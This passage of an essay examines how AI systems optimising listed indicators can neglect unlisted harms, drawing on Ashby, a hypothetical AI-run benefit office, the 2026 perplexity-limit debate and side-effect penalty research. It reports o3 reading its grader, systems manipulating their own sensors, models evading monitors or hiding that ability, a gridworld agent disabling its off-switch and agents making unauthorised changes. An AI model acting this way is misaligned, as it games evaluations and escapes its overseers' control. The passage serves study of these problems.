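A ministry needs staff to turn away thousands of eligible households, and those staff can object. If each of 300 caseworkers has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the problem to somebody outside, the chance that at least one does so is 95 per cent. Three hundred copies of one model don't offer the same protection, because they are likely to share blind spots and react to the same case in much the same way. A model could be more conscientious than the average official, but if it isn't, there may be no more conscientious colleague to report the problem.

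The system may also influence its own sensors. If it records households that cannot supply the second proof as "incomplete applications", they never appear in the figures for refused claims. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a search that tries different ways of recording claims will keep those that improve the indicators. Models trained to earn scores may also look for information about how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues report that both early and late versions of o3 searched for the grader or read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests. Ministers would probably also ask the system which indicators to keep. If it recommends dropping whichever indicator causes the most disruption, they may lose the one that is detecting harm.

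An AI system has some advantages over a human caseworker, but they help only if somebody looks for excluded households. The system can keep a complete record of its decisions, and it has no career to protect. An auditor can also give it the same claim again with one detail changed, which is impossible with a caseworker who remembers the first version.

### Whether institutions would go this way

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a similar process for society as a whole in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, so society gets better at pursuing easily measured goals than goals that are hard to measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime. Christiano expected people to manage for a while by noticing such problems and improving the measures. As the systems became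 more complex, however, correcting them would itself require trial and error, which would need easily measured goals of its own. In Ashby's terms, the slow loop that is supposed to repair the government would develop the same fault.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a reason institutions might then stop serving people even if no AI seizes power. States have had to look after their citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the revenue and help enforce the law, a state loses less by neglecting its citizens. Votes and laws still constrain it, but these constraints may weaken too as people lose economic and cultural influence.

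This argument is about the strength of a link, as in the earlier two-variable example, where a weaker link meant a later alarm. Human welfare has been fairly strongly linked to what states need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that link. Their case is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size, because governments can deliberately add links, as they did when they gave the vote to people whose labour they could have had without it.

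A common reply is that language models differ from the single-minded optimisers in the theory because they have learned a great deal from human writing about what people value, beyond what any list contains. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a version of this point, arguing that GPT-4's good grasp of human values should make people more optimistic about specifying them to a machine. A model in charge of housing benefit would certainly have learned that eligible families should receive it.

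Some evidence suggests that models act on such knowledge. Opus 5 agents did not cancel other users' jobs, even when cancelling them might have raised the total. In the clinic, they often gave an urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This lowered their score and was wrong under the clinic's rules, but it may reflect concern for the patient who already had the slot.

But o3 also knew what its users wanted and cheated anyway, so knowledge alone is not enough. The model must also give that knowledge enough weight when a score rewards something else. Zhou and colleagues add that a model may be able to pursue a goal but fail to recognise when it applies. They warn that agents may put efficiency ahead of consent, reversibility and third parties. In the benefit example, each new form looks like a reasonable precaution against fraud, so a model that cares about claimants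 might approve every one without considering their combined effect.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will take over institutions quickly. They argue that organisations adopt new technology only as fast as people can change their habits, rules and structures, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. This would give governments time to see small failures before large ones. Adoption has been much faster in software. One forecast cited by Paliskara and colleagues is that a single tool, Claude Code, will write more than 20 per cent of public code contributions on GitHub by the end of 2026. However, programmers can test code in minutes, much faster than anyone can test a housing policy.

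Slow adoption also helps only if people use the time to look for unlisted harms. In the imaginary benefit office, the number of excluded households grew without any sudden change, never rising by more than 5,000 in a year. An institution can come to depend on AI without deciding to, as officials use it first to summarise evidence, then to draft options and eventually to recommend one.

### What governments have deployed

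The best-known public deployments fall well short of AI-managed governance. In September 2025 Albania gave the title of minister for public procurement to Diella, an AI assistant that had been helping citizens get official documents online. The prime minister, Edi Rama, said Diella would make public tenders free of corruption, but the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it. The title alone doesn't let Diella change policy in response to an indicator.

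In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an office to build an AI system that would help draft laws, track their effects using public data and suggest amendments. People would still decide whether to adopt each amendment, so the system could not complete the feedback loop without them. Their judgement can protect values missing from its targets only if they can evaluate suggestions as fast as the system makes them.

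British officials have used AI as part of a sensor. In 2025 the Scottish Government tested a tool called Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about cosmetic procedures into themes. Officials found the results very similar to their own reading of the responses. A tool like this doesn't adjust policy, but if officials stop reading the responses themselves, they may never learn of a concern that fits none of the themes.

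Road charges come closest to an AI system managing a public target, although their methods are older and simpler than modern AI. Since 1998, Singapore has adjusted its electronic road charges to keep traffic within a range of speeds, such as 45 to 65 kilometres per hour on expressways. Officials review the charges periodically and can lower them when traffic moves faster than the range. On Interstate 66 near Washington, software changes the toll for solo drivers every few minutes to keep traffic moving. In the system's first week, in December 2017, the toll for a journey of about ten miles reached $40.

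The toll software did not track what commuters could afford, but the price was on a sign above the road, so drivers and journalists noticed it at once. A household that loses its benefit in the imaginary benefit system sees only its own rejection. The toll software also has far less power than that system, since it can change a price but not its own sensors, its target speed or the rules about who has to pay.

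## How to choose the set, and what each addition costs

The imaginary benefit office kept three indicators within limits, and none of them counted the eligible households that received nothing. Suppose the government adds that number as a fourth indicator, with an upper limit of 1,000. After the first rent increase, the budget covers only about 95,200 of the 100,000 households, so no procedure can meet all four limits. The system will keep changing its procedures until ministers raise the budget or cut the benefit. The extra indicator is useful because it forces ministers to make a choice they had avoided, but claimants have to cope with changing forms in the meantime.

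A list of everything people care about would almost certainly contain many such conflicts. Even a list without conflicts takes longer to satisfy as it grows. How much longer depends mainly on whether the system can deal with its variables separately.

### How the search grows with the list

Ashby imagined an animal that needs a single setting to suit several environments. It tries settings at random, and each has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment. The search takes a second on average for one environment, about a minute and a half for three, and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. Ashby considered success at the millionth trial equivalent to failure.

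He then compared three ways in which N variables might become stable, if each has a probability p of doing so in any second. For a thousand variables and a probability of one half, the average waits are:

| How the variables become stable | Formula for the wait in seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | (1/p)^N | 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | N/p | 2,000 seconds |
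| All searching at once, each keeping its success | roughly log₂N, when p is 1/2 | about 11 seconds |

Ashby's book gives 8 minutes and half a second for the last two waits, apparently because he multiplied by p where his formulas divide by it. His formula for the last case, 1/p, also gives the wait for a typical variable instead of the slowest of the thousand. The corrections don't change his conclusion, since the first wait is still impossibly long and the others are short.

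Car number plates give a more familiar example. Someone who wants to see ten cars in a row with plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will have to wait for about 10 billion cars. Someone who is content to see a 0, then at some later point a 1, and so on, needs only about a hundred. (Ashby put this at fifty, but ten waits of ten cars make a hundred.)

Some animals learn separately in different parts of the body. In an experiment Ashby quotes, G. H. Parker fed a sea anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating food with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side took only the food. When Parker moved to the other side, the tentacles there accepted the paper and had to learn from scratch, but their mistakes did not undo what the first side had learned.

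Variables are entangled when a setting that corrects one is liable to upset another. A list of entangled variables behaves like the top row of the table, so each addition multiplies the wait by 1/p. The width of the new variable's limits therefore matters a great deal. If the chances are independent, adding a hundred entangled variables has these effects:

| Share of settings that suit each new variable | Increase in the search time |
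|---|---|
| 99% | 2.7 times |
| 90% | about 38,000 times |
| 50% | about 10^30 times |

Designers who want a long list of variables can keep the search manageable by giving most of them wide limits. The result is better when the variables tend to improve together than when they compete.

Protecting more variables lengthens the search, which can also harm the variables still off the list. Where random drift accumulates, it grows with the square root of the number of changes of setting. Adding ten entangled variables, each satisfied by half of all settings, makes the search 1,024 times as long and the drift 32 times as large.

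Adding triggers makes false alarms more frequent. If each trigger has an independent 1 per cent chance of misfiring in any month, a system with ten triggers has at least one false alarm in about 10 per cent of months. With a hundred triggers, that rises to 63 per cent. Each false alarm may make the slow loop discard a setting that was working.

These figures are for a system that draws its settings at random. An engineer who knows how each control affects each variable can calculate a setting that works for a thousand variables without testing any settings, so a capable planner could handle a much longer list than a homeostat could. But that knowledge is often missing in public policy, and a government that has to find out by experiment whether a reform works still has to do part of the search.

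### Size, connection and stability

The search times so far don't show how common stable settings are in a large system. Ashby thought that if the human brain, with its 10 billion or so nerve cells, worked like a magnified homeostat, it would have practically no chance of finding a stable setting. He returned to the problem with Mark Gardner in *Connectance of Large Dynamic (Cybernetic) Systems* (1970). They used a computer to generate random linear systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, and varied the share of possible links between variables that were present. Every variable would have been stable on its own. The chance of stability fell as they added links, and more abruptly in the larger systems. Gardner and Ashby suggested that a very large system would stay stable up to some critical level of connection and then suddenly become unstable.

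The ecologist Robert May found a formula for that level in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). If the number of variables is large, a random system is almost certainly stable when

s√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1. Here n is the number of variables, C is the share of possible links that are present, and s is the typical strength of a link, measured against the rate at which a variable returns to normal by itself. For example, a system with 100 variables, 5 per cent of the possible links and a typical strength of 0.4 scores 0.89, so it should be stable.

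Listing a variable as essential leaves n unchanged, because the variable was already part of the system, but the responses that hold it within limits can create new links. A finance ministry that starts tracking unemployment may change taxes whenever unemployment rises, and the taxes affect prices, wages and much else. If such responses raise the share of links from 5 to 7 per cent, the score rises to 1.06 and the system is probably unstable. This example is pessimistic, because May's links are random, whereas a competent ministry chooses its responses to steady the economy.

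The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. May used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two versions of a community of 12 species. With 15 per cent of the possible links placed at random, the community had almost no chance of being stable, but when the same number of links were confined to three separate groups of four species, the chance was about 35 per cent. Real ecosystems also differ from random ones in the kinds of link they contain. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that predator-prey links, where one species gains from the other's loss, allow larger stable systems than random links do.

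Adding a variable therefore creates little difficulty if it can be controlled separately from the others, but can create a great deal if it is entangled with them. A city can limit noise near its airport with little effect on how it manages its reservoir. Limits on rents, new building and rent arrears are harder to combine, because a policy aimed at any one of them is likely to affect the other two. Ashby illustrated the value of separation with learner drivers, who may steer towards the pavement whenever they change gear. With practice, changing gear stops affecting the steering, so drivers can correct one without disturbing the other.

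Since nobody can list everything, someone has to select. The methods available differ in the kind of variable they are likely to miss.

### Ranking variables by sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose listing the attributes that matter most at the margin. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The first term is the utility people gain from slightly more of the attribute, and the second is the resources that the increase uses. An attribute ranks highly if putting a small amount of resources into it does a lot of good.

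In the content recommender, every attribute adds one unit of utility per unit, and its square counts against the budget, so its sensitivity is 1 ÷ 2sᵢ. The ranking changes as the system moves resources between the two pairs of attributes:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Sensitivity of the first pair | Sensitivity of the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
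| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The designers should list revenue and engagement quality at the start, because listing diversity and well-being instead would lower utility from the first step. But even this choice starts to do harm if they keep it after the ranking has reversed.

Theorem 3 gives two conditions under which any improvement in the proxy also improves utility, within some region around the present state. The proxy must cover the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, and it must value them as people do when everything else stays at its present level. Within that region, moving a unit of resources from an unlisted attribute to a listed one adds more value than it removes. This advantage grows in proportion to the distance the system moves, but the errors from treating sensitivities as fixed grow with the square of that distance, so the guarantee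 may fail further away.

The theorem also requires an "efficient" robot, one that reduces an unlisted attribute only as much as it must to improve the proxy. Without this assumption, a robot could destroy a huge amount of community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the only safe course would be to switch it off immediately. Ashby's slow loop is not efficient in this sense, because a random setting may ruin an unlisted variable without helping a listed one. An ultrastable system therefore lacks the theorem's protection even if its list includes the most sensitive variables.

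The sensitivity rule tends to leave out whatever is plentiful. Community well-being ranks low at the start because the system has 7 units of it, and it ranks high only after most of it is gone. A government could leave clean water and public order off its list for the same reason. Ashby's displacement test, which pushes a variable far from its usual value, would be more likely to reveal their importance. A designer can correct the ranking by recalculating it as conditions change, but only if someone notices the change in time.

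Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing what people value. Someone who can say how much a small increase in each attribute is worth has already solved much of the problem that made the list incomplete. The rule helps most when people know what they want but the system can handle only a few variables, and least when they have overlooked something entirely.

### Variables that reveal the state of others

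Chemical engineers face a similar choice, because a plant has thousands of quantities to measure and relatively few valves to adjust. In *Plantwide control* (2000), Sigurd Skogestad describes one solution, which he calls self-optimising control. The engineer looks for a few variables that the controllers can hold constant to keep the whole plant close to its best operation despite disturbances. Skogestad compares this to running a marathon. A runner who keeps a constant speed will struggle on the hills, while one who keeps a constant heart rate slows down uphill and speeds up downhill without having to calculate the best pace.

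A good variable has to track the best operating point and also respond strongly enough to measure. Suppose that the best value of a control, u, always equals some outside condition, d, which varies between −1 and 1. The cost of missing the best value is the square of the distance from it. Measurements are subject to errors of up to 0.1, and the controller holds one of three signals at zero:

| Signal | Largest distance from the best value | Largest cost |
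|---|---|---|
| u | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 0.05(u − d) | 2 | 4 |
| 2u − 1.6d | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The second signal is exactly proportional to the mistake the controller is trying to avoid, but it is so weak that measurement errors swamp it. The third is slightly wrong in principle but does far better. A government choosing an indicator may similarly prefer a rough measure that responds clearly over an ideal one that hardly moves. For the benefit office, the number of people using food banks might be such a measure, because a rise could reveal exclusions before the shelters fill.

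This method shortens the list, since one revealing variable can stand for dozens of others. But the engineer chooses that variable by comparing costs, and it reveals only what those costs include. Holding a constant heart rate keeps a runner's effort sensible, but it doesn't show that the runner's knees are wearing out. The variable must also remain revealing once it is used for control. A reactor's temperature still means the same thing when someone sets a target for it, but people may find ways to move a social indicator without moving what it used to reveal, as in Goodhart's law.

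### Lists that experts draw up

Climate scientists also have a list of "essential" variables, although they use the word differently. The Global Climate Observing System, a programme sponsored by several international agencies, selects its Essential Climate Variables by three criteria. A variable must be critical for describing the climate and its changes, scientists must be able to observe it worldwide with proven methods, and the cost must be reasonable. The 2022 list has 55 variables, including sea level, soil moisture and the temperature of permafrost.

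None of these variables has a limit that triggers anything. The list specifies sensors, so adding entries doesn't make any search longer, which is why it can have 55. Its weakness is that the last two criteria exclude anything scientists cannot yet measure worldwide at reasonable cost, however important.

The planetary boundaries are closer to Ashby's scheme because they do have limits. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine of them in *A safe operating space for humanity* (2009), for processes such as climate change, species loss and freshwater use. They put each boundary at the cautious end of a zone of uncertainty, just as a critical state lies inside the limit it protects. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the zone extends to 450. The 2025 *Planetary Health Check*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that the world had crossed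 seven of the nine boundaries, most recently the one for ocean acidification.

Crossing a planetary boundary does not automatically change any policy. Carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, about two decades before anyone proposed the boundary, and by 2025 it was above 420. The ozone layer is one of the two processes still within their boundaries, and it has something like a slow loop. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments review scientific assessments every few years and have repeatedly tightened the limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. The availability of substitutes probably also contributed a good deal to the treaty's success.

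The boundaries are strongly linked, which can help here. Clearing a forest releases carbon, destroys habitat and alters rainfall, so stopping it improves several variables at once. Fertiliser is harder to manage, because using less of it protects rivers but may lead farmers to clear more land for the same harvest.

Experts can include slow or distant harms that voters do not notice and that no existing cost function covers. They will still miss what their field has not discovered. A list from 1960 would probably have omitted the ozone layer, since Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first published their warning that refrigerants could damage it in 1974. Experts may also disagree with the public about what deserves protection, and a criterion such as "critical for describing the climate" gives them no authority to decide that question.

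### Floors that legislatures and courts set

A political decision can protect something simply because people think nobody should go without it. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state must guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living, covering physical survival and some participation in social and cultural life. The court ordered the legislature to recalculate its benefit rates by the end of the year because it had not used a transparent method to set them, but did not name an amount. In 2019 the same court struck down rules that cut claimants' basic benefits by 60 per cent or more for breaches such as refusing a job.

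In both cases, the ruling acted as a trigger by forcing a change in the law. It depended on complaints from individual claimants, so it did not require a statistic that tracked hardship across the whole country. A right can therefore protect people whose hardship doesn't show up in an average. The imaginary benefit system could exclude 4,800 households while its indicators looked healthy, but any one of those households could take the government to court.

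Rights are hard to satisfy together when they conflict with each other or with a budget. In the recommender, floors of 4 on all four attributes use 64 of the 100 units available and leave many possible states. Floors of 5 leave only one, and floors of 5.1 leave none. Legislators who raise each floor in a separate vote may not notice when they have made the whole set impossible to meet. The system would then either search forever or break a floor that nobody chose to give up.

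This method also reflects who has political influence. It can protect things no engineer would include in a cost function, but it tends to neglect children, foreigners, animals and people not yet born. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. The method also easily misses harms that take specialist knowledge to detect, because few people know to campaign about them.

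Each of these methods includes some things that another leaves out. It seems sensible to let a political process decide what must have a floor, and to ask experts what could threaten those things without anyone noticing. Engineers' methods can then help find measurements that give early warning. Sensitivity is a reasonable guide to where additional effort should go, but low sensitivity is a poor reason to stop protecting something.

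### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026 two leading AI companies disagreed about which variable should limit the growth of AI capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the first proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He chose perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, the task it learns in pretraining. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

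Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. In Ashby's terms, loss would be the essential variable, and a lab that crossed the limit would have to stop its present course until its safeguards met the milestone.

Loss has some of the qualities Skogestad looks for, since a single number has tracked a wide range of abilities. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), Pachocki argued that loss had remained a reliable gauge while benchmark tests became outdated within months. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear at losses below 0.8.

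OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on 30 November as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

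The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores that Kaplan cited. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

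OpenAI's figures support this too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. This corresponds to the earlier two-variable example when c is close to 0, so y grows and x hardly changes. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit on loss would catch some of the recent progress. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a highly useful measure.

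*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, even within prediction, a less accurate model can have a lower perplexity if it is confident enough. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

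Kaplan's second objection is that labs could evade a limit on loss by changing how they train a model, so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. They would give up almost nothing by doing this. This is manipulation of the sensor, like the ambulance services' "corrected" response times. It would be hard to detect at present because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). An independent body could test every model on the same secret texts and measure loss per character, which would remove much of the difference in units, but a lab could still deliberately train a model to predict those kinds of text badly.

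The last drawback is that a limit covering only pretraining would give labs a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to protect human control could therefore reduce it, just as a target for first appointments led hospitals to sacrifice follow-up ones.

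Kaplan wants labs to track three more things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would be easier to accommodate than most additions because all three are upper limits on what AI can do. A lab can satisfy any number of such limits by not training a more capable model, so adding them does not make a safe setting harder to find. It would cause more pauses, though, including some from false alarms, and labs have a reason not to pause because they need to maintain revenue. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

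The amount of computation used in training, an older measure, has also become less reliable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art. Labs have learned to get more capability from each operation, so a model trained with the same number of operations can now be stronger than legislators had in mind.

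The list should include loss, because it may show progress in pretraining before anyone has tested the finished model, but loss should not be the only entry. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that the share of AI development done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Monitoring quality is the closest of these to what the limit is supposed to protect, but it is also the hardest to measure. A model that can evade its monitors might also hide that ability in a test, so a low score for evasion could mean either that the model is safe or that the test failed.

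## Ways to protect what the list leaves out

A list of essential variables will omit something people care about, however carefully they choose it. A designer can try to protect the omitted variables without naming them, by limiting what the system may change or by making it less certain of its goal. People can also watch for harm and change the list in time.

### Limiting side effects

The most direct remedy is to let a system improve the listed variables only if it leaves everything else as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Proposition 2 that this works in their model, provided the proxy scores the listed variables as the person would with the unlisted ones at their starting levels. As long as the unlisted variables stay there, the proxy's score equals the person's utility, so the system cannot raise one without raising the other.

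However, the gain may be zero. The content recommender started with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units in the budget, and the remaining 2 are just enough to keep revenue and engagement quality at 1. The system does no harm, but utility stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

Outside a model, any action changes something, so no system can hold everything else constant. In 2018 and 2019, researchers looked for penalties that would grow with the size of an agent's side effects. They tested their work in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of a few squares. For that reason it is now mostly of historical interest, though later proposals still build on it.

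Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised an agent for putting other states of the world out of reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(a, s), 0)

Here a is the present state and b is the baseline state. The sum runs over all N possible states s and counts only losses of reachability relative to b. R(x, s), the reachability of s from x, is 1 if x and s are the same state, shrinks with every step the agent needs to get from x to s, and is 0 if the agent can never get there.

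In one test, a box blocked the agent's way to its goal. The agent could take the shortest route by pushing the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. It took the short route both without a penalty and under an older penalty based only on whether it could return to the baseline, because both routes made an exact return impossible. Under the relative reachability penalty, it took the longer route, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

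The choice of baseline also caused problems. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating sushi is an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues then used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. With this baseline the agent left the dish alone, but in another test, where it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, it often collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, as it would have done without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

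Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of extra goals that it did not have to pursue, and penalised it for changing how well it could pursue them. They called this attainable utility preservation:

reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ is the highest score the agent could still achieve on extra goal i after acting or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of three extra goals if it did nothing. A shortcut that changes these scores to 10, 4 and 13 shifts them by a total of 9. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 9/30, or about 0.2. For a careful route that lowers one score by 1, the penalty is only about 0.02.

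The extra goals could be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 of them, but five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. A broken object gets in the way of many goals, so even an arbitrary goal tends to register the damage. They compared the method with relative reachability, using the baseline in which the agent never acts, and with an agent that had no penalty:

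| Test | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not push a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Do not bump into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Do not disable the off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Do not put a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Do not block a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch test shows why Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch loses no abilities, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. The agent penalised for both passed the test only when it could plan several steps ahead. A simpler version that learned without a model of its surroundings disabled the switch.

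Penalising gains also discourages improvements. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have a reason not to use it. They also imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. The designers could weight the penalty by toxicity, but then they would have to specify what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

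Doing nothing can be an unsafe baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash, so almost any other outcome looks acceptable by comparison. In the housing benefit office, if 10,000 eligible households already receive nothing when the AI system takes over, a penalty on change discourages the system from reducing that number, just as it discourages any other change.

These penalties also do little about drift, so impact limits are mainly a remedy for sacrifice. In the two-variable example, y grows whether or not the system acts, so comparing the outcome with inaction shows no side effect to penalise. Comparing it with the starting state would show the growth, but the same kind of comparison left the restaurant customer without a meal.

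The strength of the penalty is hard to set. *Low impact agency* (2023) observes that the agent does nothing if the penalty is too high and may still do great damage if it is too low. Lindner and colleagues add that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer who lowers the penalty in steps skips it. Even within that range, a penalty can do harm. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which used a more complex environment with patterns that changed by themselves, a penalty led agents to destroy newly formed patterns to bring the world closer to its starting state.

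Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength automatically. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and update λ after each action:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm that people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 per cent, each harmful action raises λ by 19 times as much as each harmless one lowers it, so in the long run no more than about one action in twenty does harm. In one experiment, weak overseers used this method to restrain a stronger coding agent with deliberately bad aims. But if nobody watches a variable, harm to it goes undetected and counts as a loss of 0, which lowers λ and loosens the penalty.

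Designers can avoid measuring "everything else" by listing what an agent may change and forbidding the rest. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applied this standard to 11 language models in 201 office tasks. For example, a model asked to answer a customer's email might also add an unauthorised comment to an internal record. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent across models, all of them older than the best now available. Software outside the agent can also enforce such limits. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions one guard, POLAR, that blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

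Permissions cover only what a system does directly. The benefit system has permission to change forms, and families lose their benefit because of the new forms.

### Revising the list as conditions change

A list that was right at the start can become wrong as the system acts on it, so people can treat it as temporary and review it regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in Proposition 3 that regular reviews cannot make a wasteful robot safe, because it could do its damage before the first review.

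Proposition 4 concerns an efficient robot, which takes from unlisted attributes only what it needs. At each review, people list the attributes that rank highest by the sensitivity rule, and the robot works on those until the next review. Utility is certain to rise at every stage if

speed of change × time between reviews < safe distance

The safe distance is how far the world can move before an improvement in the proxy might stop being an improvement for people.

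Suppose the recommender's list contains revenue and engagement quality, and each rises from 1 by 0.1 units a day. Both reach 5 on day 40, when utility peaks at 20. After that, optimizing the same list lowers utility. People who review the list every week will notice by day 42, when utility has fallen only to 19.98. People who review it every 30 days will see an improvement on day 30, but by day 60 utility will have fallen back to 16. If the system works ten times as fast, even a weekly review comes too late, because by day 7 the system has finished and utility is 14.1.

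"Time between reviews" has to include the time people need to notice a problem, agree on its cause and act. The benefit system is unlikely to meet the condition, because it is revised weekly while homeless people are counted yearly. Faster reviews would help, but so would revising the system less often, which may be easier to arrange.

Reviews also cannot restore what is already lost. Turner and colleagues note that correcting an agent's goal doesn't help if its earlier actions have made the right goal unreachable. An impact penalty can keep more options open until the next review, so the two remedies work better together.

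Proposition 5 combines them. At each review, people list the attribute where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and the robot holds all the others constant. In the recommender, people might first list revenue, at 1, and diversity, at 7. The robot moves both to 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. Next they list engagement quality and well-being, which also move to 5, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The impact limit alone achieved nothing from the same starting point because both plentiful attributes were off the list. Listing a plentiful attribute lets the robot take from it while counting the loss against the gain elsewhere.

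The result assumes that each extra unit of an attribute is worth no more than the last, that people can see every attribute and judge its worth, and that the robot can leave the others alone. It proves that the combination can work, but few real systems will meet all of these conditions.

### Making the system uncertain about its objective

A system that treats its list as complete will act as if people were indifferent to everything they did not mention. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that it should instead treat the list as evidence of what its designers want, written with particular situations in mind. They assume that

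P(list | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well a system following the list would serve the true goal in the situations the designers considered, and β measures how good the designers are at writing lists. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible true goal given the list.

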